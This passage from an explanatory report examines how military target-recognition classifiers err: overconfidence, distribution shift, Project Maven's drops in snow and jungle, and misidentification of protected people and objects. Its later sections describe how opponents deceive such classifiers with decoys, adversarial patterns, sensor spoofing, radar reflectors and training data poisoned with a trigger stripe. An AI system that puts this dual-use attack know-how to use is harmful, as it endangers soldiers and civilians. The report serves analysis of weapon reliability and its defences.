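Requiring a minimum score screens out some of these objects, but not the ones that look most like a known category. Chen, Xiao and Fang (2026), in *Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns*, trained a classifier on 50 types of aircraft in civil photographs and tested it on 50 other types. Counting only the unfamiliar aircraft that scored at least 0.9 for some known type, the standard thresholding method accepted 86.9 per cent as that type. With an older, weaker image encoder, the figure was 48.4 per cent. The stronger encoder therefore made this problem worse, although it raised the share of familiar aircraft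 that the system named correctly from 10.1 to 49.5 per cent.

Chen and colleagues reduced the 86.9 per cent to 7.1 per cent with a method that also checks whether the image is close enough to training examples of the proposed type. But the method also rejected 69.8 per cent of the familiar aircraft. A drone crew might accept missing that many targets over a town full of civilians, but an air-defence battery that rejected seven in ten real missiles would be useless. Engineers can also add a "none of these" category and train it on photographs of other things, which helps to the extent that they anticipate what the classifier will encounter.

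A classifier can misidentify even a category on its list if the training images for that category are incomplete. Shaya trained a network on radar images of 30 vehicle types from two viewing angles and 10 types from only one, then tested it on all of them at the angle missing for those 10. When the two angles were 45 degrees apart, the network labelled 89.5 per cent of the images of those 10 types as one of the other 30. Shaya calls such answers "confident", but he counted labels and did not measure confidence.

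### What a confidence score is worth

To check whether a model's scores match how often it is right, as they do in a calibrated model, testers group its answers by score and compare the average score in each group with the share of correct answers. Suppose a model calls 1,000 vehicles tanks, with these results:

| Average score | Vehicles | Really tanks | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 200 | 110 | 55% |
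| 0.80 | 300 | 195 | 65% |
| 0.95 | 500 | 400 | 80% |

The model is overconfident, as neural networks often are according to *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026). The usual measure is expected calibration error, which groups answers by confidence and averages the gaps between confidence and accuracy, weighting each gap by its group's share of the answers. Here it is 0.2 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.15 + 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.13.

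An operator who trusts the score of 0.95 expects 25 mistakes among the 500 vehicles in the bottom row, but there are 100. The previous section's rule for setting the threshold also gives the wrong result. A commander who sets the threshold at 0.95 considers a mistaken strike 19 times as bad as a missed tank. If only 80 per cent of the vehicles at that score are tanks, firing at them makes sense only for someone who considers a mistaken strike less than 4 times as bad as a missed tank.

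Engineers often correct overconfidence by dividing the raw numbers by a constant, called the temperature, before applying softmax. With raw numbers of 3, 1 and 0, a temperature of 2 lowers the tank score from 0.84 to 0.63. The classifier still labels the vehicle a tank, because dividing by the temperature never changes which category scores highest.

Developers choose the softmax temperature using images whose correct labels they know, so it is right, at best, for similar objects, and an unfamiliar object may look like none of them. Softmax also depends only on the differences between the raw numbers, so 3, 1 and 0 produce the same scores as −7, −9 and −10. An object that fits every category badly can therefore get the same 0.84 for "tank" as one that fits "tank" well. The score measures how much better "tank" fits than the other categories on the list. If the object is an ambulance and ambulances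 are not on the list, a score of 0.84 for "tank" does not mean there is an 84 per cent chance that the object is a tank.

*Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) reviews earlier studies that found medical image classifiers were overconfident even after calibration. Calibration also gets worse when conditions change.

### Measured error rates

Recent public tests give very different results depending on the images. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues, 2026) used 289 images of vehicles cropped from three public videos from Ukraine. *Towards Autonomous Aircraft Surveillance from Nanosatellites* (2026) tested a small model intended to run aboard a satellite.

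| Test | Images | Categories | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| van Woerden and colleagues | Public photographs | 18 types of military vehicle | 81.0% for one model without extra training; 93.3% for another after full retraining |
| Alblas and colleagues | Frames from three videos | Military vehicles by function | 81%, 45% and 88%, by video |
| Shaya | Radar (MSTAR) | 10 military vehicles | 99.1% |
| Shaya | Radar (ATRNet-STAR) | 40 types of civilian vehicle | 90.8% |
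| *Towards Autonomous Aircraft Surveillance from Nanosatellites* | Overhead images | 22, mostly aircraft types | Over 95% for almost every category; 37% for runways |

Van Woerden and Alblas both work at TNO, a Dutch research organisation. The 81.0 per cent in the first row comes from the same pretrained model that Alblas and colleagues used on the videos. The video test had broader categories, such as "armoured personnel carrier" instead of a specific make of vehicle, which should have made it easier. The model still got fewer than half the vehicles right in the second video, where the picture quality was poor. The sample is small, though, and frames from one video are so similar that 289 images amount to far fewer independent tests.

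The labels used to score a classifier can be wrong. In the satellite study, some apparent false positives were real aircraft that the people labelling the images had missed.

None of the vehicle tests measures how often the model would mistake buses, tractors and sheds for tanks in images of an ordinary town. Every test image contains a vehicle from the model's list, so the tests show only how often it confuses one listed vehicle with another. Without that false-positive rate, nobody can calculate what share of the model's alarms would be right. Alblas and colleagues note that few public collections of military vehicle images exist. No military or manufacturer appears to have published an error rate, measured in combat conditions, for the classifier in a weapon now in service.

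### Protected people and objects

The Geneva Conventions protect medical units that carry the red cross, red crescent or red crystal. These emblems are not hard to find in a clear photograph. *Developing a Trusted Human-AI Network for Humanitarian Benefit* (2021) includes a picture in which a standard object detector has marked red crosses on the tents and trucks of a mobile military hospital, but one picture is not enough to estimate how often the detector would miss an emblem.

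Weapons also use sensors that the protective emblem was not designed for. An emblem painted on metal may barely show on a thermal camera if the paint and the metal are the same temperature. *A Cross-Frequency Protective Emblem* (2023) therefore proposes a version that the sensors on autonomous weapons could recognise. Sending a facility's coordinates instead does not guarantee its safety. Attacks hit protected facilities at Kunduz in 2015 and al-Atareb in 2021 even though their GPS positions had been passed on.

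Suppose an emblem is clearly visible to the sensor in 60 per cent of approaches to an ambulance, and the detector finds 90 per cent of those emblems. A rule against firing at anything with a detected emblem would then protect 54 ambulances in 100. The other 46 would depend on the rest of the system for protection. Failure to detect an emblem is therefore poor evidence that a vehicle is a lawful target.

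Surrender and injury are harder to recognise. Under Additional Protocol I, soldiers are *hors de combat*, or out of the fight, if they are in enemy hands, clearly express an intention to surrender, or are too badly wounded or sick to defend themselves, provided they commit no hostile act and do not try to escape. A man lying on the ground may be wounded or aiming a weapon, and the two may look the same in a single frame. Whether raised hands signal surrender depends on what the person does next. A model that correctly labels someone an "enemy soldier" may still miss that he is *hors de combat* and must not be shot. *Developing a Trusted Human-AI Network for Humanitarian Benefit* describes recognising protected symbols and signs of surrender as anything from easy to difficult, "but not impossible".

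Dual-use vehicles raise the same difficulty. A pickup may carry a machine gun in the morning and vegetables in the afternoon, and "pickup" is the right label both times. Just Security's *A Feasible Precaution Ignored* points out that aid agencies use armoured cars, travel in convoys and stay in regular contact with armed groups, so their movements can look military. Even a tank can be the wrong target. French retells the story of a US Marine colonel ordered to destroy three tanks in Somalia in 1992. When the turrets turned towards his unit, his men asked to fire first. He refused, and Somali children who had been playing in the abandoned tanks climbed out of the hatches.

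### Software errors and human errors

*A Feasible Precaution Ignored*, published on 1 April 2026, argues that the US Department of Defense has no specific requirement for targeting algorithms to recognise aid workers, and no clear standard for measuring whether they do. It opens with four strikes, none of which is a documented classifier error. In the two with the best public evidence, humans misread the situation.

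In Kabul in August 2021, an American drone strike killed an aid worker and nine other civilians after observers mistook water jugs for explosives. A strike cell in Qatar had made a series of assumptions over eight hours, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Axios' *Pentagon review finds no violation of law in drone strike* (2021) reports that the Air Force's inspector general blamed "execution errors combined with confirmation bias and communication breakdowns". He was describing people, though Just Security's article calls confirmation bias a common problem with AI. His full report is classified, so we can't rule out from the public record that software also played a part.

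An Israeli drone killed seven people working for the charity World Central Kitchen in Gaza in April 2024. Soldiers thought someone in the group getting into a vehicle was carrying a rifle, according to Michigan Public (2024). JURIST's *Israel dismisses two military officers over World Central Kitchen attack* (2024) quotes the general who investigated as saying, "It may have been a bag." The army had approved the convoy's route but had not told the drone team. ABC News' *Australian inquiry blames Israeli military failings for fatal drone attack* reports that an Australian inquiry found mistaken identification and failures to follow procedure, and concluded that the soldiers had probably mistaken the convoy's armed guards for Hamas operatives. At least one car had the charity's logo on its roof, although Bellingcat's *Strike That Killed World Central Kitchen Workers* (2024) notes that its visibility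 depended on the drone's optics. A detector trained to recognise only the red cross, crescent and crystal would have ignored the logo even if it had been clearly visible.

The third case is a November 2023 strike near the Lebanese border that killed a grandmother and three granddaughters after their family had loaded water jugs into a car. Just Security's article describes a "very real possibility" that an algorithm matched the scene to a car-bomb pattern, but says outsiders cannot know how the target was selected. It also calls the role of AI unclear in the fourth case, the strike of 28 February 2026 on a school in Minab, Iran. Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, puts the death toll at 175 or more, mostly schoolgirls, and holds the Pentagon responsible rather than the software.

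The four strikes are weak evidence about how often algorithms fail. The article's case for testing emblem recognition doesn't depend on them, because the test requirements have a gap regardless of who or what caused these deaths. People label the training images, so models can also learn human mistakes. If analysts label water jugs as explosives, a model trained on their labels will tend to do the same.

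### Uneven errors between groups of people

Targeting aids that classify people may make more mistakes about some groups than others. For example, software that flags "armed fighters" might scan 10,000 civilians, made up of 9,000 townspeople and 1,000 herders. If it wrongly flags 0.5 per cent of the townspeople (45 people) and 8 per cent of the herders (80 people), its overall false-positive rate is only 1.25 per cent, but herders, a tenth of the civilians, make up nearly two-thirds of those wrongly flagged. French makes a similar point about medical triage, where a system with fewer errors overall would still be unacceptable if it consistently underestimated one race's or sex's chances of survival.

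A classifier may misrecognise people of a kind that was rare in its training images. The usual example is software that labels a child with a stick as an adult with a gun, and *The Machine Got it Wrong?* asks whether the training data contained any children with sticks. A sensor company's targeting algorithm made a cruder mistake in a demonstration in October 2020, when it marked a tree and a person walking through a car park as identical targets, according to Popular Science's *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields*.

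The software may also correctly identify an object or activity but apply a poor target profile, one that civilians can fit. Farmers carry guns to protect livestock. In some countries road crews dig at night because it is cooler, which can look like planting bombs. People in Gaza often change phone numbers because they have lost their phones or service in the fighting. *The Machine Got it Wrong?* concludes that nobody can completely remove bias from such a system, and that commanders should use it only where its assumptions hold. The paper also objects to calling these outputs machine errors, because that shifts attention from the people who chose to act on them.

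No one appears to have published error rates by group for a weapon or targeting aid that classifies people, so the size of these differences is unknown. The remedy depends on the cause. More photographs of herders should help if the software mistakes their sticks for rifles, but not if the herders are carrying rifles. Even a perfect rifle detector would flag them in that case, so someone has to change the profile.

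## How errors grow when conditions differ from the training data

Most of the accuracy figures above come from tests on data that resembled the training data, such as new images from the same collection. Conditions in war rarely match the training data so closely, because the seasons change and soldiers keep changing their vehicles and habits to survive.

### Changes in appearance, mix and meaning

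Distribution shift can change how objects look, how common each kind is, or what they mean.

In covariate shift, or changed appearance, the images differ from those in training but the correct label for each object stays the same. An enemy tank is still an enemy tank if snow covers it, smoke hides half of it or the drone looks down from a steeper angle. Even small changes can cause errors. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote the book *Project Maven* (2026), told The Wire China that a drop of sea spray can disrupt tracking on a drone boat with one camera.

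In a changed mix, or label shift, the proportions of different kinds of objects change, but each kind looks the same as before. Suppose a drone uses an image model to detect tanks on a road, and civilian traffic returns when a curfew ends. The model's hit rate and false-positive rate stay the same, but tanks now make up a smaller share of the vehicles, so a larger share of its alarms are false.

In the podcast *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine*, Bateman and Manson (2026) discuss an American argument that the military could accept more classification errors at sea during a war in the Pacific, because civilian ships would have had time to leave and nearly everything left would be hostile. This argument fails if fishing boats stay in the area.

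Changed meaning, or concept shift, occurs when an object looks the same but the right answer is different. Russia and Ukraine both use T-72 tanks. If Ukrainian soldiers capture a Russian T-72 and drive it back to their own lines, a Ukrainian drone that targets T-72s may identify the tank correctly and attack its own side.

A building's use can also change. The school struck in Minab, Iran, stood inside a Revolutionary Guard compound until a wall separated it from the rest of the site sometime between 2013 and 2016, according to Air Force Times. People briefed on the preliminary findings told CNN that the target coordinates came from outdated intelligence. If so, the error came from an old database entry, but a classifier trained on old labels would fail in the same way.

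Here *x* is the sensor data and *y* is the correct answer. If appearance changes, P(*x*) changes but P(*y* | *x*) does not. If the mix changes, P(*y*) changes but P(*x* | *y*) does not. If meaning changes, P(*y* | *x*) changes. Real shifts often combine these. In winter, for example, snow changes how the scene looks, and tractors leave the fields, which changes the mix of objects.

### Why a good test result may not carry over

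A test measures average accuracy over the conditions it includes. If condition *c* accounts for a share *w*(*c*) of the objects a weapon meets, and the model's accuracy in that condition is *a*(*c*), then

accuracy in use = Σ *w*(*c*) × *a*(*c*)

Suppose a model classifies 990 of 1,000 summer images correctly, so its summer accuracy is 99 per cent, give or take about 0.6 points. If 30 per cent of the objects it classifies in use are in snow, its overall accuracy is 0.7 × 0.99 + 0.3 × *a*(snow). Nobody has measured *a*(snow), its accuracy in snow, so overall accuracy could be anywhere from 69 to 99 per cent. Testing the model on a million more summer images would remove nearly all the sampling error but barely narrow that range.

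### Measured drops in radar recognition

Radar images depend heavily on how the radar takes them. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025) lists the sensor, the resolution and the viewing angle among the factors that change the images' statistics.

Shaya measured the effect of a new location by training a network on 40 types of civilian vehicle in two simple scenes and testing it in three cluttered ones. The network identified 96.8 per cent of vehicles correctly in held-out images from the training scenes, but only 22.8 per cent in the new scenes. When he removed the background and trained and tested on the vehicle alone, accuracy in the new scenes rose to 30.8 per cent. The background therefore caused some of the errors, but most of the drop remained without it. Published results for other networks on this test, using the same kind of image, range from 12.9 to 33.6 per cent.

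These figures count every confusion between two models of lorry as an error, so they probably overstate how often a weapon would mistake a lorry for a tank. No comparable test seems to have measured that rate.

Shaya also changed the radar's depression angle, which is how steeply it looks down. Each network in the table trained on the same number of images, all taken at one angle. The figures on the diagonal come from held-out images at the training angle.

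| Trained at | Tested at 15° | Tested at 30° | Tested at 45° | Tested at 60° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15° | 88.0% | 54.6% | 41.0% | 22.4% |
| 30° | 58.5% | 87.8% | 71.0% | 30.0% |
| 45° | 47.4% | 71.9% | 89.2% | 41.6% |
| 60° | 29.7% | 38.7% | 49.8% | 82.8% |

Averaged over all of Shaya's experiments, accuracy was 57 per cent when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees from the test angle, 39 per cent at 30 degrees and 26 per cent at 45. Spreading the same number of training images over two or three angles did not help, because fewer of them then came from the angle closest to the test angle. Shaya did not test whether a larger training set would change this.

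Militaries often lack real images of enemy vehicles from every angle, so some train classifiers on simulated ones. In *Combining SAR Simulators to Train ATR Models with Synthetic Data*, Camus, Houssay and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on radar images simulated from 3D models of ten vehicles found online, then tested them on real radar images from the MSTAR dataset. Accuracy was 80.6 per cent with one simulator, 86.4 per cent with another and 87.9 per cent with both. The classifier trained with both labelled 20.4 per cent of the T-72 images as T-62s, an older tank of similar size. Several of the team work for the company that develops both simulators, and the French defence ministry partly funded the study.

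This is better than most earlier attempts, for which *Fast Generation of Representative Synthetic Dataset with Salsa to Train ATR Models* (2026) lists results of 55, 65 and almost 71 per cent. It also lists a result of almost 95 per cent, from a method that needed real images as well. Networks trained on real MSTAR images get about 99 per cent, but part of their advantage may come from recognising the ground around each vehicle, which a simulator does not copy.

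### The Air Force's missile detector

In Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior US Air Force intelligence officer, describes a test of an experimental target recognition program. The program first received data from a sensor looking for a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle. When it then received data from a different sensor looking for several missiles from almost directly above, it was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time". Air & Space Forces Magazine (2021) included the article in its news digest of 13 December 2021.

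The 90 per cent in the headline was the program's own confidence, not an accuracy that testers had measured, and Simpson gave no accuracy figure for the original conditions. His account is therefore better evidence that the program was overconfident when conditions changed than of how far its accuracy fell. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed together, so it is impossible to tell which caused the drop. Air Force Times later wrote that the program scored 25 per cent "in real conditions", but Defense One describes only a test.

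### Project Maven in jungle and snow

Project Maven is a US military programme that began in 2017 by using image models to find objects in drone video. In 2024 Bloomberg published Pentagon figures for its accuracy, which Air Force Times repeats. Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time overall, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. In conditions such as bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's accuracy fell below 30 per cent.

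*Point, click, destroy* (2026), a review of Manson's book, reports that models that succeeded 70 per cent of the time in Afghanistan managed 30 per cent in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground. Manson told The Wire China that in Ukraine in 2022 the algorithms could not recognise objects in snow. They also could not distinguish tanks that had lost their turrets, so they were no use for assessing damage. Detection scores fell to between 10 and 30 per cent and recovered only after retraining.

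Maven had problems besides distribution shift. Kraus (2026) writes in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* that more than half of its early detections were wrong. *Point, click, destroy* reports that Maven still made ten incorrect detections per square kilometre long after it arrived in Ukraine. At that rate, a search of 1,000 square kilometres would produce 10,000 incorrect detections. On its record day, the American unit using Maven passed 267 possible targets to Ukraine. If the search area held 267 real targets and Maven found them all, fewer than 3 in 100 of its detections would be correct.

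These numbers are better evidence of the direction of the effect than of its size. Most of the later ones come from a single reporter, and it is unclear from any of the accounts whether "accuracy" means the share of objects found or the share of labels that were correct. Manson also says the team struggled to measure accuracy partly because it had no human baseline, which is hard to reconcile with the 84 per cent figure.

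### Vehicles that change shape

Soldiers often alter their vehicles for reasons unrelated to software. In Ukraine, Russian crews have welded metal cages and sheet-metal sheds over tanks to protect them from drones. From above, a shed can hide the turret and make the outline a plain rectangle, more like a farm trailer than the tanks in older photographs. Engineers can add pictures of these tanks to the training set, but the model may then label farm trailers as tanks.

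Smaller changes affect radar too. Camus and colleagues point out that turrets rotate, doors open, and crews add or remove fuel tanks. *Robust SAR ATR on MSTAR with Deep Learning Models* (2022), an earlier paper by members of the same team, tested methods that had scored about 90 per cent on real images after training on simulated ones. When the team added T-72s and BMP-2 infantry vehicles that differed from the simulated versions, and stopped centring the vehicles exactly, the best accuracy was 49 per cent. Shifting the training images at random raised it to 66 per cent, so the change in centring caused part of the drop.

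A weapon's own success can also cause distribution shift. Suppose an army has 80 ordinary tanks, which a drone's model recognises 90 per cent of the time, and 20 tanks under sheds, which it recognises 30 per cent of the time. Overall, the model recognises 78 per cent of the tanks. If the drones destroy every tank the model recognises, 8 ordinary tanks and 14 covered ones survive. The model would recognise only 52 per cent of those, even though no crew has altered a vehicle and the model has not changed.

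### Out-of-distribution detection

Out-of-distribution detection compares a new image with the training images and flags it if the difference is too large. One method uses the model's features. Suppose two features average 4 and 2 for the tanks in the training set, with standard deviations of 0.5 and 0.2, and a new object has features of 5 and 2.6. The software measures each gap in standard deviations, squares the results and adds them:

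((5 − 4) / 0.5)² + ((2.6 − 2) / 0.2)² = 4 + 9 = 13

If the features are independent and normally distributed, 95 per cent of familiar tanks score below about 6, so a system with that cut-off flags the object.

The method assumes that unfamiliar objects have unfamiliar features, but an ambulance may have nearly the same features as a military lorry, and the software then does not flag it. A lower cut-off catches more such objects but also rejects more real targets, as Chen and colleagues' stricter check did with familiar aircraft. Even at the original cut-off, the system flags one ordinary tank in 20.

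Counting labels over an hour might reveal a change in the mix of vehicles, but checking images one at a time can't, because each bus on the reopened road looks like the buses in the training set. The captured T-72 is a harder case because its picture may be identical to one in the training set, so only information from outside the image can help. The Decoder reports that some targeting experts hope software could automatically check buildings against public services such as Google Maps and flag anomalies for a person to review.

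### Abstention

A classifier that abstains gives no label when its confidence is too low, and the system then holds fire or refers the decision to a person. The cost rule from earlier extends to this case. Abstaining is best when its cost, C_A, is smaller than both (1 − *p*) × C_FP and *p* × C_FN. C_A might include the delay while an operator looks.

Suppose a mistaken strike carries a penalty of 99, a missed tank a penalty of 1 and asking the operator a penalty of 0.5. The system should fire on its own only if *p*, the probability that the object is a tank, is above about 0.995. It should ignore the object if *p* is below 0.5 and ask the operator in between.

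This works only if *p* is roughly right and the model gives its wrong answers lower scores than its right ones. Distribution shift can break both conditions. About three in four of the Air Force program's answers were wrong, but if most of its scores were near 0.9, a rule to abstain below 0.8 would have stopped few answers.

Shaya proposes a rule that uses the angle of the image instead of the score. A radar system usually has the angle of each image, so it can find the nearest angle in its library for every candidate vehicle and pass the image to an analyst when the gap is large. He did not test the rule, and his data came in steps of 15 degrees, so the right cut-off is unclear. The rule would also miss a change of scene at a familiar angle.

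Someone must also be available to check the images on which the model abstains. If a crew's drones examine 200 objects an hour and the model abstains on 5 per cent, the crew has ten images to check each hour. If snow raises the rate to 60 per cent, the crew has 120, or one every 30 seconds. A drone that has lost its radio link can't send images to the crew, so it doesn't attack when the model abstains.

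### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives a set of labels instead of one, and guarantees how often the set will contain the right label. Engineers start with calibration images, which are labelled images that were not used in training. For each image they calculate a misfit, equal to 1 minus the score the model gave the correct label. With 99 images and a target of 90 per cent, they sort the misfits from smallest to largest and use the 90th as the cut-off. In general, with *n* images and a permitted error rate α, they use the misfit in position (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

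Suppose the cut-off is 0.7, so the system lists every label that scores at least 0.3 for a new image. Scores of 0.84 for "tank", 0.11 for "truck" and 0.04 for "tractor" give a set containing only "tank". Scores of 0.48 for "tank", 0.41 for "truck" and 0.11 for "tractor" give a set containing both "tank" and "truck", so a cautious system holds fire.

The set contains the right label if the new image's misfit is no larger than the 90th smallest calibration misfit. If the new image comes from the same source as the other 99, its misfit is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, ignoring ties, so the chance that it takes one of the first 90 is 90 per cent. This holds even if the model is inaccurate or poorly calibrated, although a poor model will produce large sets.

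The argument holds only if the new image resembles the calibration images. If all 99 show summer and the new one shows snow, its misfit will tend to rank near the top. Suppose the correct label scores below 0.3 in 60 per cent of snowy images. Because the cut-off is still 0.7, the sets for snowy images contain the right label only 40 per cent of the time, and the system gives no warning. If one image in five is snowy, overall coverage is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4, or 80 per cent, instead of the intended 90.

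Even when the guarantee holds, it applies to the average over all objects, not to the share of correct shots. In the town with 5 tanks among 5,000 vehicles, 90 per cent coverage allows about 500 sets without the right label, even if the calibration images came from the same town. If a tenth of those sets contain only "tank", the system wrongly clears 50 vehicles for attack, along with at most 5 real tanks, so at least nine in ten of the vehicles it clears are the wrong ones.

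Some versions relax the requirement. Calculating a separate cut-off for each class protects against changes in how common each class is. When the images themselves look different, engineers can give more weight to the calibration images that resemble the new conditions, but they need to know how much more common such images have become. Weighting cannot correct for snow if the calibration set contains no images of it. Other versions adjust the cut-off after each mistake, but they need the correct label soon afterwards, which a drone that explodes on impact cannot provide.

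### Retraining

Retraining adds labelled images from the new conditions to the training set. It works if there are enough images, the labels are right and the conditions last until the new model is ready. Maven's recovery in Ukraine is the best public example. The team collected satellite images of the Russian tanks lined up on the road to Kyiv, and its suppliers retrained their algorithms on those images. Bateman and Manson say the retraining happened "overnight", but Manson told The Wire China that the recovery took time, which a military may not have in the opening days of a war.

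A shortage of labelled images often limits training. A single Maven algorithm might need 10,000 of them, according to *Point, click, destroy*. In *ARMOR*, Wang, Lau and colleagues (2026) point out that each aerial camera site has its own geometry, altitude and lighting, so people have to label images for that site and usually produce only hundreds. Maven's first labellers were volunteers from the armed services, some of whom got so fed up that they scrawled expletives on the images.

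Incomplete retraining can make some errors worse. In one test, Shaya gave the network training images from a new angle, 45 degrees away, for only 30 of 40 vehicle types. At that angle, accuracy was 68.6 per cent on those 30 types and 9.0 per cent on the other 10, compared with 22.4 per cent when no type had images from that angle. The network had apparently learned to classify anything seen from the new angle as one of the 30. Testers who checked only those 30 would see a large improvement and miss the errors on the other 10.

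More photographs of T-72s will not help a model tell a captured T-72 from an enemy one unless the captured tank looks different. Soldiers can paint a marking on it, and engineers can train the model to look for that marking, but the enemy can paint the same marking on its own tanks.

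## How opponents deceive the classifier, and how well defences work

An enemy can cause errors deliberately, for example by copying a friendly marking onto its own tanks, whereas snow and unfamiliar viewing angles cause them only by chance. An opponent can look for the model's worst weakness, exploit it with every vehicle, and switch to another once engineers fix it. Error rates measured without an opponent are therefore a poor guide to how often the classifier will fail against one.

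### What the opponent wants

An opponent's simplest aim is to hide a target, which causes a false negative. If a hunting drone's model doesn't recognise a supply truck, the truck can reach the front.

An opponent may instead create a false target so that the other side wastes ammunition on it. RFE/RL's *Zebra Trucks* gives a reported price of $6,000 for the Hornet, an American-made attack drone that Ukraine uses. If a Hornet hit a mock-up truck that cost $500 to build, Ukraine would lose a drone worth 12 times as much as the decoy.

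The third aim is to make a friendly or civilian object look hostile. An air-defence battery may then shoot down an aircraft from its own side, or a drone may attack a bus. The drone's operators may be blamed for the attack, but whether they are legally responsible for an error that an enemy provoked is a separate question.

The easiest kind of deception depends on the weapon. A drone that attacks only what matches a narrow target profile is easy to hide from, because almost any change to the target can break the match. A battery that treats everything without a friendly IFF reply as hostile is easier to trick into firing on its own side.

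### Decoys, patterns, false signals and bad training data

| Method | To hide a target | To create a false target | To make a harmless object look hostile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoys and concealment | A net or new paint on a tank | An inflatable tank | A dummy gun on a farmer's pickup |
| Adversarial patterns | A printed pattern that lowers a truck's score | A pattern on bare ground that scores as a tank | A pattern that raises a bus's tank score |
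| Sensor spoofing | A stolen IFF code on a hostile aircraft | Radar echoes of a missile that isn't there | Jamming that drowns out a friendly IFF reply |
| Corrupted training data | Tanks labelled as trucks | Sheds labelled as tanks | Ambulances labelled as military lorries |

Decoys can fool people, hand-written rules and learned models. A flare draws an early heat-seeking missile away from an aircraft because the missile steers towards the hottest thing it senses, and the flare is hotter than the engine.

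Decoys also make each alarm less likely to be right. In the earlier hypothetical trial, the model labelled 18 tanks and 4 other vehicles as tanks, so 82 per cent of its alarms were right. If the enemy adds 40 inflatable tanks and the model labels 32 of them as tanks, only 18 of its 54 alarms are right, or 33 per cent. The model still finds as many real tanks as before, but two in three strikes are wasted.

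Sensor spoofing works on very simple triggers. Since the Second World War, minesweepers have towed cables and noisemakers that reproduce a ship's magnetic field and sound, so that an influence mine explodes with no ship above it. Partly to counter this, some mines let a set number of ships pass before exploding, so the minesweeper has to repeat the sweep without knowing how many times. The Harpy, which homes in on radar transmissions, has similar weaknesses. A radar crew can switch off its transmitter or set up a cheap decoy transmitter some distance away.

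An opponent can sabotage a classifier before the weapon is launched by corrupting its training data. Suppose an opponent gets 200 pictures of tanks with a yellow stripe, all labelled "truck", into a training set of 10,000, and no other picture shows the stripe. The model can then learn that the stripe means "truck". It still labels ordinary tanks correctly, so testing it on them would not reveal the problem. The opponent may not need access to the files. Project Maven's suppliers retrained their models on satellite images of Russian tanks near Kyiv, and an army that expects such retraining can park inflatable tanks among the real ones so that the model learns to label both as tanks. There seems to be no public report of corrupted training data in a weapon now in service, though outsiders would be unlikely to notice it.

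### How an adversarial pattern works

Designers of adversarial patterns use a computer to search for the change that most disturbs a model's answer. Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Vulnerabilities*, a survey of the field, write the problem as

maximise D(F(*x*), F(*x* + δ)), with δ no larger than ε

Here *x* is the image, F(*x*) the model's output, δ the change to the image, D the difference between the two outputs, and ε the limit on the change. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong answer. In a targeted attack, the attacker searches for the change that brings the output closest to a chosen wrong answer, such as "tank".

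Small changes to an image can have a large effect because a model adds up so many numbers. Suppose a very simple model calculates its raw number for "tank" by multiplying the brightness of each of 10,000 pixels, on a scale from 0 to 1, by a weight of +0.02 or −0.02 and adding the results. An opponent darkens every pixel with a positive weight by 0.02 and brightens every pixel with a negative weight by 0.02, which people would hardly notice. The raw number falls by 10,000 × 0.02 × 0.02 = 4. If the raw numbers were 3 for "tank", 1 for "truck" and 0 for "tractor", and the other two don't change, the tank score drops from 0.84 to 0.09. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out and would typically move the raw number by only about 0.04, so a model can cope well with noise and still fail against an opponent.

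Nobody outside the drone can adjust each pixel in its camera's image. A printed pattern affects only the part of the image it covers, so it has to change that part much more, and people can usually see it. It also has to work once printed, from many distances and angles, and in different light.

The search is easiest for a white-box attacker, who has the model itself and can calculate how each change affects the output. A grey-box attacker knows part of it, such as the type of network or the kind of training images. A black-box attacker cannot see inside the model. They can sometimes send it images and study the outputs, but not when the model is on an enemy's drone. They must then design the pattern against a substitute, called a surrogate model, and hope that it also works on the real one.

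Opponents can gain white-box knowledge of a classifier by recovering the weapon that carries it. In July 2026 a Russian drone killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia, as Meduza's *NYT* (2026) reports. Investigators examined computer modules from that attack and from intact test drones. None of the modules were encrypted, so the investigators could read the stored terrain images and the code that listed the drone's target classes, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*. The article doesn't mention the image model, but anyone who can read the rest of a module can probably copy the model too.

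### Radar reflectors and scale models

A corner reflector is a set of metal plates at right angles that sends a radar pulse back the way it came, so it appears as a bright spot in a radar image. In *SAIPAS* (2025), Lemeire, Law and colleagues simulated an opponent who places these reflectors on and around a vehicle to make a recognition model misidentify it. Earlier simulations assumed that the opponent knew which direction the radar would look from, but theirs did not.

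With four reflectors and full knowledge of the network's internals (a "white-box" attack), the simulated attack fooled one widely used radar network 69.1 per cent of the time. When the radar views used in planning were 90 degrees apart, the fooling rate was 37 per cent. That fits the earlier finding that a vehicle's radar image changes greatly with the viewing angle, which makes deception harder as well as classification.

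All of these attacks were carried out in software, and Lemeire and colleagues point out that nobody has physically demonstrated one on an imaging radar. Fooling rates also normally count any wrong label, including mistaking one enemy tank for another, which makes no difference to a weapon. On the other hand, people find radar images hard to read, so an analyst is less likely to notice a few odd bright spots than a strange pattern in a photograph.

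Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks*, studied painted camouflage for a black-box attacker, who can't see inside the target model. Camouflage designed against one surrogate model often fails on others because it exploits quirks they don't share. Designing against several surrogates at once can help, but a change that fools one model may make the vehicle easier for another to recognise. Liu and colleagues developed a method to reconcile these conflicts and used a driving simulator to design their patterns. On 1:18 scale vehicles, the camouflage succeeded about 66 to 73 per cent of the time.

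Those rates are high for an attacker without access to the real model. But a car at that scale is about 25 centimetres long, and a test on it can't include the mud, dust and haze that come between a drone and a full-sized truck.

### What happens when the camera moves

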